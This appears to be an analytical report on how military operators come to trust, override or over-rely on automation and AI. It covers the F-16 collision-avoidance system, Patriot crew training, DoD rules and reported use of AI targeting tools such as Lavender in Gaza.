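To separate generation from age, researchers would have to ask several birth cohorts the same questions over many years. Here is how old three cohorts would be in surveys five years apart:

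| Year of birth | 2026 survey | 2031 survey | 2036 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 40 | 45 | 50 |
| 1996 | 30 | 35 | 40 |
| 2006 | 20 | 25 | 30 |

Researchers could compare 30-year-olds in 2026 with 30-year-olds in 2036, who would belong to a different generation. They could also follow people born in 2006 from age 20 to 30. But AI would be changing throughout, so they would still need outside information about the period effect, p. For instance, they might assume that a well-publicised AI failure affected everyone's trust equally, then check whether that assumption seemed reasonable.

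The study would also have to separate age from rank, which is relatively easy in an army because people of the same age can hold different ranks. A 35-year-old sergeant and a 35-year-old major belong to the same generation but have different responsibilities, and people who join late can be older than their superiors. Researchers would need to record training, combat experience and which systems each person had used. They would also need to keep surveying people who left the service, so that they didn't mistake a change in who stays for a change in attitudes.

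Besides answering questions about trust, participants would need to make decisions with AI advice, as the West Point cadets did. In at least one task, the AI's error rate should stay the same in every survey. AI in 2036 will probably be much more reliable than AI in 2026, so people who rely on it more may be responding sensibly to better machines. With a fixed error rate, researchers could tell whether people had become more likely to follow wrong advice or reject right advice.

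This research would need many participants. Suppose one group changes its answer 25% of the time and another 20%. If each person made one decision, researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need fewer if each person made several decisions, but a single class of senior officers would probably still be too small. A military academy could start more cheaply by giving the same task to every incoming class. Within a few years it would know whether new cadets rely on AI differently from earlier ones, though it would take much longer to learn how they rely on it as colonels.

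## How trust changes in trials, exercises and daily use

Surveys record what people think at one moment, often about systems they have never used. Trials and daily service can show how trust changes once people work with a real machine. The best long-run case is a safety system on the F-16 fighter that takes the controls when the jet is about to hit the ground. Pilots resisted it before it entered service. By the third year of an Air Force study they trusted it highly, although most had apparently never experienced it taking over.

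### Questionnaires, sensors and behaviour

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask people about it. Ranes and colleagues gave 17 military pilots six questions about automation in general before the experiment, and twelve about the system after each trial. But answering questions interrupts the work, so a questionnaire usually has to come before or after the decision being studied.

Sensors can record heart rate, pupil size and gaze without interrupting anyone. The signals are harder to interpret, since a pilot's heart may race because of the autopilot or an incoming missile. Ranes and colleagues think such signals reflect stress more directly than trust, and left them out of their analysis. Gaze is probably more informative, because a pilot who keeps looking back at the autopilot's display is checking it, but gaze doesn't show whether the checks were necessary.

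Of the measures of trust, behaviour is the closest to what a commander needs to know. An earlier review by Ranes and others rated it the best kind of measure for aeromedical settings and recommended five behaviours to measure. Each of these can also have causes other than trust.

| Behaviour | What researchers record | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | The operator follows the system's recommendation | Orders to follow it |
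| Delegation | The operator hands over a task they could do themselves | Too much other work |
| Intervention | The operator overrides the system or takes manual control | A visible error, or a wish to practise |
| Reliance | The operator makes no attempt to override | Not watching |
| Response time | How long the operator takes to act on an alert | Distraction, or careful checking |

Researchers can't judge whether any of this behaviour was appropriate without also knowing when the machine was right. The pilots used the automation about as much when it was 70% reliable as when it was 90% reliable. Each trial lasted only about five minutes, so they may not have had time to notice the difference. Pilots who used the automation more also scored better, so relying on the less reliable version may still have been sensible.

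### Trust in armed robots

The US Army's Armaments Center has tried to measure trust in weapons specifically. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe six events at which 114 soldiers, mostly infantry, discussed, watched or used equipment such as armed drones and four-legged robots carrying guns. They argue that existing trust questionnaires are too general for this purpose and are based mainly on data from civilians or from young military personnel with little operational experience.

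A soldier might agree that a robot is reliable because it always follows its planned route, yet refuse to walk in front of it while it is firing. A general question about reliability would not reveal this distrust. The team consulted experienced soldiers at West Point and wrote questions comparing the machine with a human "battle buddy" at particular jobs. The jobs included staying concealed, providing covering fire, guarding a flank, avoiding friendly fire and carrying out orders to kill without close supervision.

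The new questionnaire had problems too. The team checked it with factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of questions people tend to answer in similar ways. Three of the four groups made sense: whether the device worked and followed the plan, whether it was negligent or dangerous, and how it compared with a soldier. The fourth contained positive questions about trust that counted in the wrong direction. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust", and suspected that a few confusing questions were the cause, including some that asked two things at once. The answers came from only 67 soldiers across three events, a small sample for factor analysis.

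In one event, 18 soldiers used drones to drop training rounds on targets, with the drones' success rate varied across three groups. The exercise ended when all three drones had broken. Another 11 soldiers rated their trust in an armed drone before training, after training, and after platoon and company exercises. Asking the same people repeatedly is a good way to follow trust over time, but the paper doesn't report how their answers changed or how often anyone overrode the drone.

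### How the F-16 takes control

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, 75% of F-16 pilot deaths happen when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, often because the pilot is disoriented or has passed out during a hard manoeuvre. Engineers had already put six warning systems on the F-16 without changing the accident rate. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and pilots ignored or switched off systems that warned them too early.

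The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, flies the recovery itself. Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014) describe how it works in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*. Navigation equipment places the jet on a digital terrain map, and the software predicts the jet's path and builds a profile of the ground nearby. The software also keeps calculating the path an emergency recovery would take. When that path is about to touch the ground profile, the software rolls the jet upright, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, and then returns control to the pilot.

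The timing was difficult to get right. If the software acts after the last moment at which a full recovery would still clear the ground, the jet crashes, but if it acts too early, it interrupts a pilot who is flying low on purpose. To find out what "too early" meant, test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which helped engineers tell whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended.

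The answer was about 1.5 seconds. Pilots would consider an automatic recovery a nuisance if it began when t was above that, so the software had to act when:

**0 < t < 1.5 seconds**

The engineers called this interval the nuisance budget, and any errors in the map, the navigation and the predicted recovery had to fit inside it. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the system acts with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds left, too little time for a pilot to recover unaided. A pilot in control would normally have pulled up by then, so the software seldom needs to interrupt one.

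### Overriding the recovery

Pilots can disable the system and, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*, end a recovery at any time. This puts the human on the loop, although the pilots who most need the system may be unconscious. A disoriented pilot could also cancel a correct recovery because it felt wrong.

Pilots can help the system as well as override it. The first pilot it saved also pulled back on the stick, reaching 7 g and recovering about 1,300 feet higher than the software would have alone. Pilots who realise they are disoriented can start an automatic recovery with a separate function, the Pilot Activated Recovery System.

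Auto-GCAS's pull-up could cause a collision with another aircraft, and some units turned the system off when flying in formation. Switching it off therefore isn't always a sign of algorithm aversion. Researchers can't tell a reasonable override from a dangerous one without knowing why each pilot turned it off.

Other research suggests that pilots dislike automation that takes over without asking. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested 24 Army aviators on simulated flying tasks. Measures of trust were better when the aviators chose to hand over a task than when the software took it. When the aviators were shown what the automation was doing and why, their workload increased but their trust did not increase significantly. Auto-GCAS also takes over by itself, but only briefly and in an emergency. Its display is also much simpler, with two chevrons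 that move toward each other as a recovery approaches.

### From resistance to high trust

ASASI's slide presentation *Distrust of Automation* (2021) says that pilots met Auto-GCAS with "fierce resistance" despite its potential to save lives. Test pilots who had flown with it were more positive. Lyons, Ho and colleagues interviewed 15 of them for *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015) and found that their trust came mainly from the lack of false alarms. The test pilots also valued the chevrons, a recovery manoeuvre that matched their own training, and the system's record in testing. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure over 103 test flights.

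The Air Force began fitting the system to operational F-16s in September 2014, then studied the pilots who used it from 2015 to 2018. Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, summarises the results:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots surveyed | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Pilots interviewed | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Trust | Highly variable, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high and universal |
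| "Activation rate" | About 10% | About 20% | About 34% |
| Understanding | Little knowledge and much confusion | The system was becoming predictable | Part of pilot training |

The slides don't define the activation rate, but it is probably the share of pilots who had experienced an automatic recovery. If so, about two-thirds of the pilots in the third year had never experienced one, and much of their trust must have come from what they had heard, seen or practised. Stories of pilots the system had saved spread through the squadrons, helped by a video of it rescuing a student. Pilots also practised with the pilot-activated version, which let them feel the manoeuvre without being in danger.

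A vivid rescue is good evidence that a system can work, but it doesn't show how often the system fails. This system's wider record was also good. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated Air Force Research Laboratory page, credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014.

Trust grew even though pilots became concerned about a new kind of nuisance activation in the second year. By the third year a fix was coming, and Lyons notes that pilots could understand, predict and control the problem in the meantime. This fits Lee and See's point that people keep using automation with a known fault if they can work around it. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, had found in the first year that pilots attributed faults to hardware problems and that activations hadn't hurt the system's reputation.

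The rise in trust was probably real, but its size is uncertain. The number of pilots surveyed fell by almost half, and it is unclear from the slides whether the same people answered each year. If sceptics were more likely to stop answering, trust would have appeared to rise even if nobody changed their mind. The researchers also worked with engineers to improve the system during the study, so pilots may have trusted it more partly because it had improved and partly because they were more familiar with it.

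The slides also do not show whether the pilots' trust was calibrated. The count of lives saved covers cases where the system was right and the pilot let it work. A full assessment would also need counts of nuisance recoveries, recoveries that pilots cancelled, and crashes with the system switched off.

High trust could create a new danger if it led pilots to fly closer to the ground. Lyons and colleagues warned that pilots might use Auto-GCAS as a "combat tool" instead of a last resort, and that the chevrons could help them do so. By the third year, pilots were using the chevrons in training and operations for strafing (diving to fire at ground targets). The chevrons may only have given them a useful extra cue. But if pilots also started pulling up later, they would have lost some of the safety the system had added, like the drivers who followed other cars more closely once they had anti-lock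 brakes.

### AI in a dogfight

Air Combat Evolution, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, aims to increase human trust in autonomous aircraft. Breaking Defense (2024) describes test flights in which an AI agent flew a modified F-16 in mock dogfights against a human pilot, with a safety pilot aboard the AI's aircraft. Officials called the results impressive but wouldn't reveal how often the AI won.

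According to AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight*, safety pilots never needed to take over in 21 test flights. This is narrow evidence about overrides, because a safety pilot is there to prevent accidents and needn't step in when the AI is merely losing the dogfight. The sample is also small. If the chance of needing a takeover were 13% per flight, 21 flights would still pass without one about one time in 20.

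The programme also tried to measure trust during flight. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* reports that in the first phase a team led by the company SoarTech modelled pilots' trust from their physiological data and their interactions with the system. The next step was to compare that trust with what the AI could do. Without the comparison, researchers can't tell whether a rise in trust is justified.

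*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026), which the programme partly funded, has the same difficulty. Pilots worked on other combat tasks during real aerial manoeuvres while an autonomous agent appeared to fly the aircraft. A system that helped them divide their attention improved their performance on those tasks, reduced their workload and increased their trust. But the abstract mentions no planted errors, so the extra trust could have made pilots slower to notice a mistake by the agent.

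*Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes a simulator experiment with 13 fighter pilots. The researchers planted drone errors in four of six scenarios to study whether one unreliable drone reduces trust in the whole group. They found that experienced pilots could tell the reliable drones from the unreliable ones. This ability matters more than a high average level of trust, because a pilot who has it can override one drone and leave the others alone.

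Test pilots may not be a good guide to how squadrons will react. In a 2026 test called Have Remy, Air Force pilots helped Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works train AI models to evade missiles (Defense One, 2026). People who help build a system learn its weaknesses early, but they may also become attached to it. The test pilots who knew Auto-GCAS well trusted it before it entered service, while trust among ordinary F-16 pilots was moderate at best in the first year of the study.

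### Maven in exercises

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps has used the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's targeting software, in exercises. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2024 report that 20 people using Maven performed about as well as the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which needed more than 2,000 support staff. They also write that Maven cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. The two staff sizes also differ by a factor of about 100, so the figure may describe a saving in labour rather than time.

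In either case, the comparison sets an exercise against a real war two decades earlier, with different communications and a different enemy. It also does not show how many of Maven's suggestions the 20 people rejected, or whether they were right to. A cell would be very efficient whether it approved every suggestion or quickly spotted the few bad ones. Exercise organisers could tell which it was doing by adding false targets and recording what the staff did with them.

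### Earned trust and habit

People may rely on a system because they have seen it perform well, or out of habit because they have stopped thinking about it. The two look the same until something changes. Reliance based on performance should fall when the system starts to fail or the operator learns that conditions have become harder, while habitual reliance should stay the same.

Civilian drivers provide some evidence of how quickly habits can form. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* followed 29 people for four weeks. In the last two weeks, drivers were more likely to be distracted or take both hands off the wheel when using a system that helped with steering than when driving manually, although the pattern differed between the three groups.

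Consistent success seems to encourage this. Kahn and colleagues cite Lyell and Coiera's finding that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

The F-16 pilots' trust probably came partly from evidence and partly from their instructors. Those who were flying in 2014 saw the evidence build up, while a pilot who arrived three years later learned the system in training from instructors who already trusted it. Researchers could try to separate the two influences by telling pilots that the terrain map for an area was out of date, then seeing whether they flew more cautiously there.

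### Rare failures, deception and consequences

Exercises are usually too short to reveal rare failures. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 coalition flights. At that rate, an exercise with 500 friendly flights would have about a 2.5% chance of producing a mistaken shootdown, and a crew that took part in a dozen such exercises would have a 74% chance of never seeing one. Even the 1,670 faultless recoveries in the Auto-GCAS tests are too few to rule out a failure rate of one in 600.

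Trust may also need to change as enemies adapt. Pilots who have come to trust Auto-GCAS over one mountain range can reasonably keep most of that trust over the next, as long as the map is accurate, because terrain doesn't respond to the system. A target classifier with an excellent record against last year's decoys may be much less reliable against this year's. The Army's force-on-force exercises include human opponents, but those opponents may have less time and motive than a real enemy to study a weapon's weaknesses. Operators who have learned to trust a system in such an exercise might need to rebuild that trust when the enemy changes tactics.

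Nobody dies when a crew in an exercise fires simulated munitions at the wrong vehicle or lets a simulated missile through. This could make crews more willing to override the machine or more willing to accept its advice without checking, and it is hard to predict which effect would be stronger. F-16 pilots, by contrast, had their own lives at stake whenever they flew with Auto-GCAS and, unlike many weapon crews, could see straight away whether the system had worked.

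## What operator training can and cannot do

To override a weapon system well, an operator has to know how it classifies objects, where it tends to fail, which independent evidence to check, how to stop it and who has the authority to do so. An instructor can test each of these directly.

| What the operator must know | How an instructor could check it |
|---|---|
| How the system classifies | Ask how it will label a friendly jet descending steeply towards the battery |
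| Where it fails | Show a hostile label and ask what could have made it wrong |
| Which independent evidence to check | Allow twenty seconds to find the track's speed or reach a neighbouring unit |
| How to stop it | Ask what will happen in the current mode if nobody touches the controls, then ask for an abort |
| Who has authority | Cut the link to headquarters and ask whether the crew may still fire |

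A gap in a single row can cause a disaster. Before the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown, the officer at the command centre either didn't know or forgot that the battery would fire once its launchers were ready.

Operators also need to learn when to leave the machine alone. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of Navy F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch. The flight computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck, and corrections by the pilot make a crash more likely. The flight manual tells pilots to stay "out of the loop" but monitor the launch closely. This simple rule works because one launch is much like another, but an air defence crew can't have one like it because the reliability of a hostile label depends on what else is in the sky.

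### Drills and hard cases

The Army board that investigated the 2003 shootdowns criticised Patriot training for its "rote drills". Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, explain that the Army taught crews to fight an air battle in much the same way it taught them to set up their equipment, as a routine to master. Drills suit equipment set-up because the right steps hardly vary. They are much less useful for deciding whether a track is really a missile, which may require the crew to notice that a case is unusual.

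Hawley and Mares base their alternative on research into how experts make fast decisions. An expert notices cues, recognises a pattern from earlier cases and recalls how to respond. Before acting, the expert imagines how that response would turn out, which requires a mental model (an understanding of how the system works). A crew that has drilled only on ordinary missiles has learned only those patterns, so it will probably respond to a false track that looks like a missile as it would to a real one.

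They therefore recommend training crews in two stages. Crews first learn to handle ordinary air battles reliably, then face what the Defense Science Board called "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises". The training uses what psychologists call deliberate practice, in which an instructor who knows the job well immediately tells crews what they got wrong and why, and they try again.

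Replaying the two 2003 shootdowns in training isn't enough, because future failures will look different. Trainees also learn to recognise scenarios and "game" them. Hawley and Mares estimate that a scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same group, so a crew that ran one scenario a week for 270 days would need 13 different ones.

The Navy had reached similar conclusions after the Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988. According to Hawley and Mares, more than ten years of Navy research found that good decisions depend mainly on situation awareness, which poorly skilled operators can't develop however good their displays are. The Navy also concluded that ships must train whole teams as well as individuals. Yet investigators listed too little integrated training among the causes of the Gettysburg shootdown in 2024.

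### What the Army adopted

The Army changed what it taught Patriot crews more than how, or for how long, it taught them.

| Recommendation | What had happened by 2017 |
|---|---|
| Teach crews that the system can be wrong | Adopted, with instruction in how to query its labels |
| Practise confusing cases | Partly adopted, by adding incidents like those of 2003 to older courses |
| Rebuild training around deliberate practice | Tried in a demonstration, but not generally adopted |
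| Give crews more time to train | No substantial increase |
| Keep people in the job long enough to become experts | Army personnel practices still moved them on too soon |

The demonstration of deliberate practice used soldiers from a working Patriot unit, new teaching modules and experienced instructors. Hawley reported in Armed Forces Journal in 2011 that it had gone well and that units could by then acquire the extra training equipment. But the teaching method, which his team considered the most important part, had received little follow-up. He didn't say how much the crews had improved, and his team had helped run it, so the demonstration is weak evidence for the size of any benefit.

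Completing a course didn't guarantee competence either. In 2005 and 2006, Hawley and Mares watched a unit prepare to test new Patriot software. The unit completed its training events, but individuals and crews did not meet their performance objectives. Hawley had long campaigned for better training, but the Pentagon's director of operational testing, J. Michael Gilmore, also criticized it. He wrote after a later test that Patriot required expertise that "exceeds the current Army training standard".

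One Patriot battalion gave new soldiers 180 days to reach the entry-level standard for crews, which people in Patriot units compared to a learner's permit, and 270 days to reach the highest level. Hawley and Mares cite an estimate that basic expertise in a complex job takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work. Even at 40 hours a week, a soldier would get only about 1,500 hours in 270 days, though earlier schooling also counts. Israel required at least 31 months of training and unit experience before fully certifying a Patriot tactical control officer. American air traffic controllers took 28 to 40 months to qualify.

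These comparisons suggest the US Army was certifying crews too early, but they don't include error rates, so they can't show how many mistakes longer training would prevent. The 5,000-hour figure is also a rule of thumb.

If the Army lengthened training, it would need many more people unless it also moved them between jobs less often. Suppose soldiers spend three years in a Patriot job. If they qualify after nine months, they serve 27 months as qualified operators. If they qualify after 31 months, they serve only five, and the Army would need more than five times as many people to fill the same posts.

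Better teamwork training might reduce the damage from frequent personnel moves. Hawley and Mares cite research on Army aircrews in which training in coordination skills, such as communicating, sharing tasks and managing risk, worked as well as keeping the same crews together. But an aircrew that works well together may still accept a wrong label that all its members find convincing.

### Failures too rare to meet in practice

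Ordinary practice is a poor way to learn about rare failures. If a system fails once in 1,000 engagements and an operator practises 50, the chance of seeing at least one failure is:

**1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%**

If a system fails once in every 1,000 engagements on average, an operator would need about 3,000 practice engagements for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. At 50 engagements a year, that would take 60 years. If there are five equally common kinds of failure, the operator has about a 1% chance of seeing a particular kind in a year of practice.

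Instructors can work around this by planting failures, such as a false track or a friendly jet labelled hostile. If they make one label in ten wrong, a trainee will see about five mistakes in 50 engagements. But the trainee may then expect one label in ten to be wrong outside training, which is 100 times the real rate.

This can badly distort decisions even if the trainee learns to recognise warning signs. In an invented example, a track moves unusually slowly for a missile in 80% of cases when a hostile label is wrong and 2% when it is right. The operator can also check a second, independent sign, such as a neighbouring unit's report, which points to a mistake in 80% of cases when the label is wrong and 1% when it is right. The table shows how well these signs identify mistakes across 10,000 hostile labels.

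| | Practice: 1 label in 10 wrong | Service: 1 label in 1,000 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels with the first sign | 800 | 8 |
| Correct labels with the first sign | 180 | 200 |
| Chance the label is wrong, given the first sign | 82% | 4% |
| Chance the label is wrong, given both signs | Over 99% | 76% |

In training exercises, the first sign almost always means that the label is wrong, so a trainee who holds fire on that sign alone will score very well. In service, the same habit would stop about 200 correct shots along with eight mistaken ones. If the crew should fire whenever the track is at least 90% likely to be hostile, it should still fire after seeing only the first sign and hold fire after seeing both. Trainees should instead learn to treat the first sign as a reason to look for the second.

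But a crew trained with one wrong label in ten would have been too trusting in the 2003 war, when two of Patriot's 11 engagements were mistakes. The right level of suspicion depends on the system and on how many enemy and friendly aircraft are in the sky. Hawley and Mares describe the goal as a fine line between "blind faith in the system and wholesale mistrust".

To teach crews to spot mistakes without making them reject correct labels, instructors could separate two kinds of practice. Some sessions could contain many failures, so that crews learn what mistakes look like, as long as instructors explain that the failure rate is artificial. Other sessions could be long and realistic, with few or no failures, and instructors would mark crews down for rejecting correct labels. Crews would also need to practise moving from a quiet sky to a crowded one, because the same label deserves less trust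 in a crowded sky.

### What experiments show about training

Feedback is the part of this approach best supported by controlled experiments. In the chatbot experiment by Jones, Wong and colleagues, feedback made people rely less on a chatbot that was always wrong and more on one that was always right. Good operator training should produce both changes. But such chatbots are much easier to judge than a weapon that fails once in 1,000 engagements.

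Practicing the task by hand also seems to help. Lee and See describe a short period of manual control that made people better at noticing failures later in the same session. Neither result shows whether the benefit would last for months or carry over to kinds of failure people hadn't seen before.

General instruction looks less promising. Twenty hours of AI training didn't stop ChatGPT's bad advice from affecting the doctors in Pakistan. In the second trial, showing reliability information on the screen raised trained doctors' scores, but the gain might disappear without it.

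Skill at the task may offer some protection against automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared studies that did and didn't find this bias. Five of those that found it had recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did something close to their real work, as they did in all four studies that found no bias. The survey suggests that the online workers had little incentive to review the AI's advice properly. Because experts differ from online workers in both skill and motivation, the comparison can't show which matters more. Expertise doesn't protect people completely, since even very experienced radiologists followed a supposed AI system's mistakes.

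The West Point study can't show whether AI training helped the cadets. Kahn and colleagues caution that reducing over-reliance doesn't automatically reduce algorithm aversion. A course that only makes soldiers more suspicious of AI could lead them to reject good advice.

An army could test its own training fairly cheaply by randomly assigning crews to ordinary drills, replays of known accidents, or varied planted failures with feedback. It would test the crews immediately afterward and again six months later, using familiar failures, new failures and many cases that the system labels correctly. If one kind of training raised the share of errors that crews caught from 50% to 70%, about 90 planted errors in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That number assumes each decision is independent. Members of one crew tend to make the same mistakes, so a real study would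 need more.

### Losing skills

Operators lose even well-taught skills if they rarely use them. The battalion whose programme Hawley and Mares examined called air battle skills "highly perishable". They advised new soldiers to review the basics before joining a crew, particularly if more than a month had passed since their initial training.

Automation makes this worse by taking over the tasks that once kept people skilled. Kahn and colleagues write that automation has made flying airliners much safer but has given pilots fewer chances to take control in complicated situations. Their skills may therefore be weakest in emergencies, when they need them most. Hawley warns that simulators only partly solve this, because extreme situations are the hardest to reproduce and routine sessions don't always build the skills they require.

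Judgement, like manual skill, could fade with disuse. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at a US Army staff school, argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* that commanders and staff officers who keep deferring to AI will lose practical wisdom, a loss they call "moral deskilling". They draw on Aristotle's view that people form their character through repeated action, so an officer who stops weighing difficult choices gets worse at it even if the software's advice is good. They also accept that officers who routinely ignore useful tools lack prudence. The mechanism is plausible, but their argument is philosophical, and they don't measure any loss of judgement.

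The most direct remedy is regular practice without the machine's help. A crew could label recorded tracks with the software's labels hidden, then compare its answers with the software's and with what each object turned out to be. Instructors could see which skills were fading, and the crew would learn where it did better or worse than the machine. This takes time away from other training, so armies have to choose which skills to preserve. Operators still need to recognise a doubtful track and know how to stop the shot, but they don't need to guide every step of a ballistic missile interception by hand, because people are too slow.

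Even recently trained skills can go out of date, because a software update may change when the system fails. Kahn and colleagues recommend standards for user understanding and, where appropriate, requalification. They contrast this with driver assistance in cars, where an update can arrive with written notes and no test. A sensible minimum for weapons would be to retest crews after any update that changes how the weapon classifies targets or what its controls do.

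### What military rules require

The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons requires training, doctrine and procedures for each system. Together with testing, these must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against a realistic enemy. An earlier version, as amended in 2017, said such measures "will ensure" this. The new wording is more realistic, because no course can guarantee that a crew will catch a rare failure. But the directive's policy section doesn't define how much confidence is sufficient or set a minimum training time or maximum error rate for operators.

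The directive makes senior officials responsible for "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon that don't use AI, and for putting the Pentagon's AI ethical principles into practice. One of those principles is that relevant personnel should have "an appropriate understanding of the technology". That wording is vague, but officials could make it testable by turning it into tasks like those an instructor might set an operator.

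This text may soon change. In a March briefing, the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed January 2023 as the directive's latest update. In June a presidential memorandum ordered what Freedberg (2026) calls a sweeping revision of earlier limits on military AI. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and called for yearly reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Just Security described the update as pending in late July. The deadline was 3 September, but no revised text appears to have become public by early December.

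The revision could affect who needs training. The current directive excludes systems that aren't weapons, so its training requirements may not cover analysts who use decision-support software to review targets. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that selects targets and directs other weapons. It also recommends including such software in training and exercises from the start.

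Congress may add its own rules. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a Senate committee approved a defence bill in June that emphasises human judgement while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. If the Pentagon fields these systems faster than it can train people, more crews will supervise weapons they don't understand well, and they may also take the blame for mistakes. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with the operator and the chain of command (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

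Kahn writes that automation bias also appears in international texts, including the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, a non-binding statement launched by the United States, and the draft text of a UN expert group on autonomous weapons. In September 2025, 42 states urged the UN group to adopt "meaningful human control". An article in The Cove, an Australian Army website, argues that this standard would have concrete consequences for training. Those consequences would depend on how states defined "meaningful". According to Hawley, the undefined US requirement for "positive human control" had little effect on how air defence units operated.

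### Testing whether a crew is ready

A testable standard would have to measure how often a crew catches the system's errors and how often it rejects correct outputs. The error-catching rate is much easier to test. If a crew catches all 20 errors that instructors plant, the instructors can be 95% confident that it would catch at least 86% of similar ones. But a crew that rejected every output would also pass this test.

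Showing that a crew doesn't reject too many correct outputs takes far longer. Suppose the system is wrong once in 1,000 outputs, the crew catches 80% of its errors, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The crew then does more harm than good if it rejects more than about eight correct outputs in 10,000. To be 95% confident that the crew stays below that limit, instructors would need to see it handle about 3,700 correct outputs without rejecting one. At one output a minute, that would take more than 60 hours.

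An army could pool results from many crews to check whether its training course works, but a good average could hide one crew that overrides far too often. A shorter test of an individual crew could still catch severe distrust. A crew that wrongly rejected 5% of correct labels would have about a 99% chance of making at least one such mistake in 100 outputs.

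## How commanders and the pace of operations limit override

Before an analyst sees a proposed target, commanders have usually decided how many targets they want that day, how sure the analyst must be of each one, and how many civilian deaths they will accept. Even a well-trained analyst can override the software only within those limits. Israel's targeting software in Gaza and a US strike on an Iranian school in 2026 show how much the limits matter, though most public information about both comes from unnamed soldiers and officials.

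### How demand for targets raises the error rate

In a hypothetical example, software ranks 1,000 possible targets by how likely each is to be genuine, and the commander decides how far down the list to go.

| Targets demanded | Share of the newly added targets that are genuine | Wrong targets added | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 97% | 6 | 6 |
| 500 | 90% | 30 | 36 |
| 1,000 | 78% | 110 | 146 |

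A commander who asks for five times as many targets gets about 24 times as many wrong ones, even though the software is no less accurate. The number of errors rises faster than the number of targets because the extra targets are weaker candidates.

The analysts also have less time to find the mistakes. If n analysts each work h hours on T targets, the average time for each review is:

**nh / T**

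Twenty analysts working ten hours each could spend an hour on each of 200 targets, but only 12 minutes on each of 1,000. A longer list contains more errors and leaves less time to check each target. Analysts depend on their commander to add staff or accept fewer targets.

### Lavender and the Gospel

A December 2024 Washington Post article described two Israeli decision-support systems. It was based on interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with them. The Gospel recommends places to strike, such as tunnels and rocket sites. Lavender gives each person a percentage score for how likely they are to belong to a militant group. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing address or phone number can raise the score. Civilians fleeing a war also move often, so changes of address probably became a weaker clue once the fighting began.

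Israel's intelligence service used to add targets slowly. Analysts needed at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer then checked each target. A former chief of staff said analysts produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza before the Gospel, which generated 100 a day.

When the war began in October 2023, the military cut the human intelligence needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one, according to two of the Post's sources. An intelligence officer said some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without any corroboration. Another person said at times the only check was whether the target was male.

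Sources told +972, the Israeli-Palestinian news site that first reported Lavender's existence, that the system had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants and that reviews took as little as 20 seconds. The Post's sources said that vetting targets from Lavender and the Gospel took between three minutes and five hours. The two accounts may describe different units or different steps in the process.

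The Israeli military disputes much of this. It denies using AI to identify terrorist operatives and has described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. An intelligence official told the Post that an officer must sign off on every recommendation. The military also said its tools had "minimised collateral damage" and made a human-led process more accurate.

### How long 37,000 reviews would take

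The table uses the reported figures to estimate the work involved, assuming every name needed one review. The last column assumes an illustrative 100 analysts working eight hours a day. The Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the military's target centre around the clock early in the war, though not all of them vetted targets.

| Time per name | Total work for 37,000 names | Time for 100 analysts |
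|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | About 2 hours |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 hours | A little over 2 days |
| 10 minutes | 6,170 hours | About 8 days |
| 5 hours | 185,000 hours | About 231 days |

Spending ten minutes reviewing each name would have been slow for a military trying to hit hundreds of targets a day, but feasible in a war that lasted many months. So if reviews did take 20 seconds, a shortage of analysts is a poor explanation, because commanders could have waited a week or attacked fewer people.

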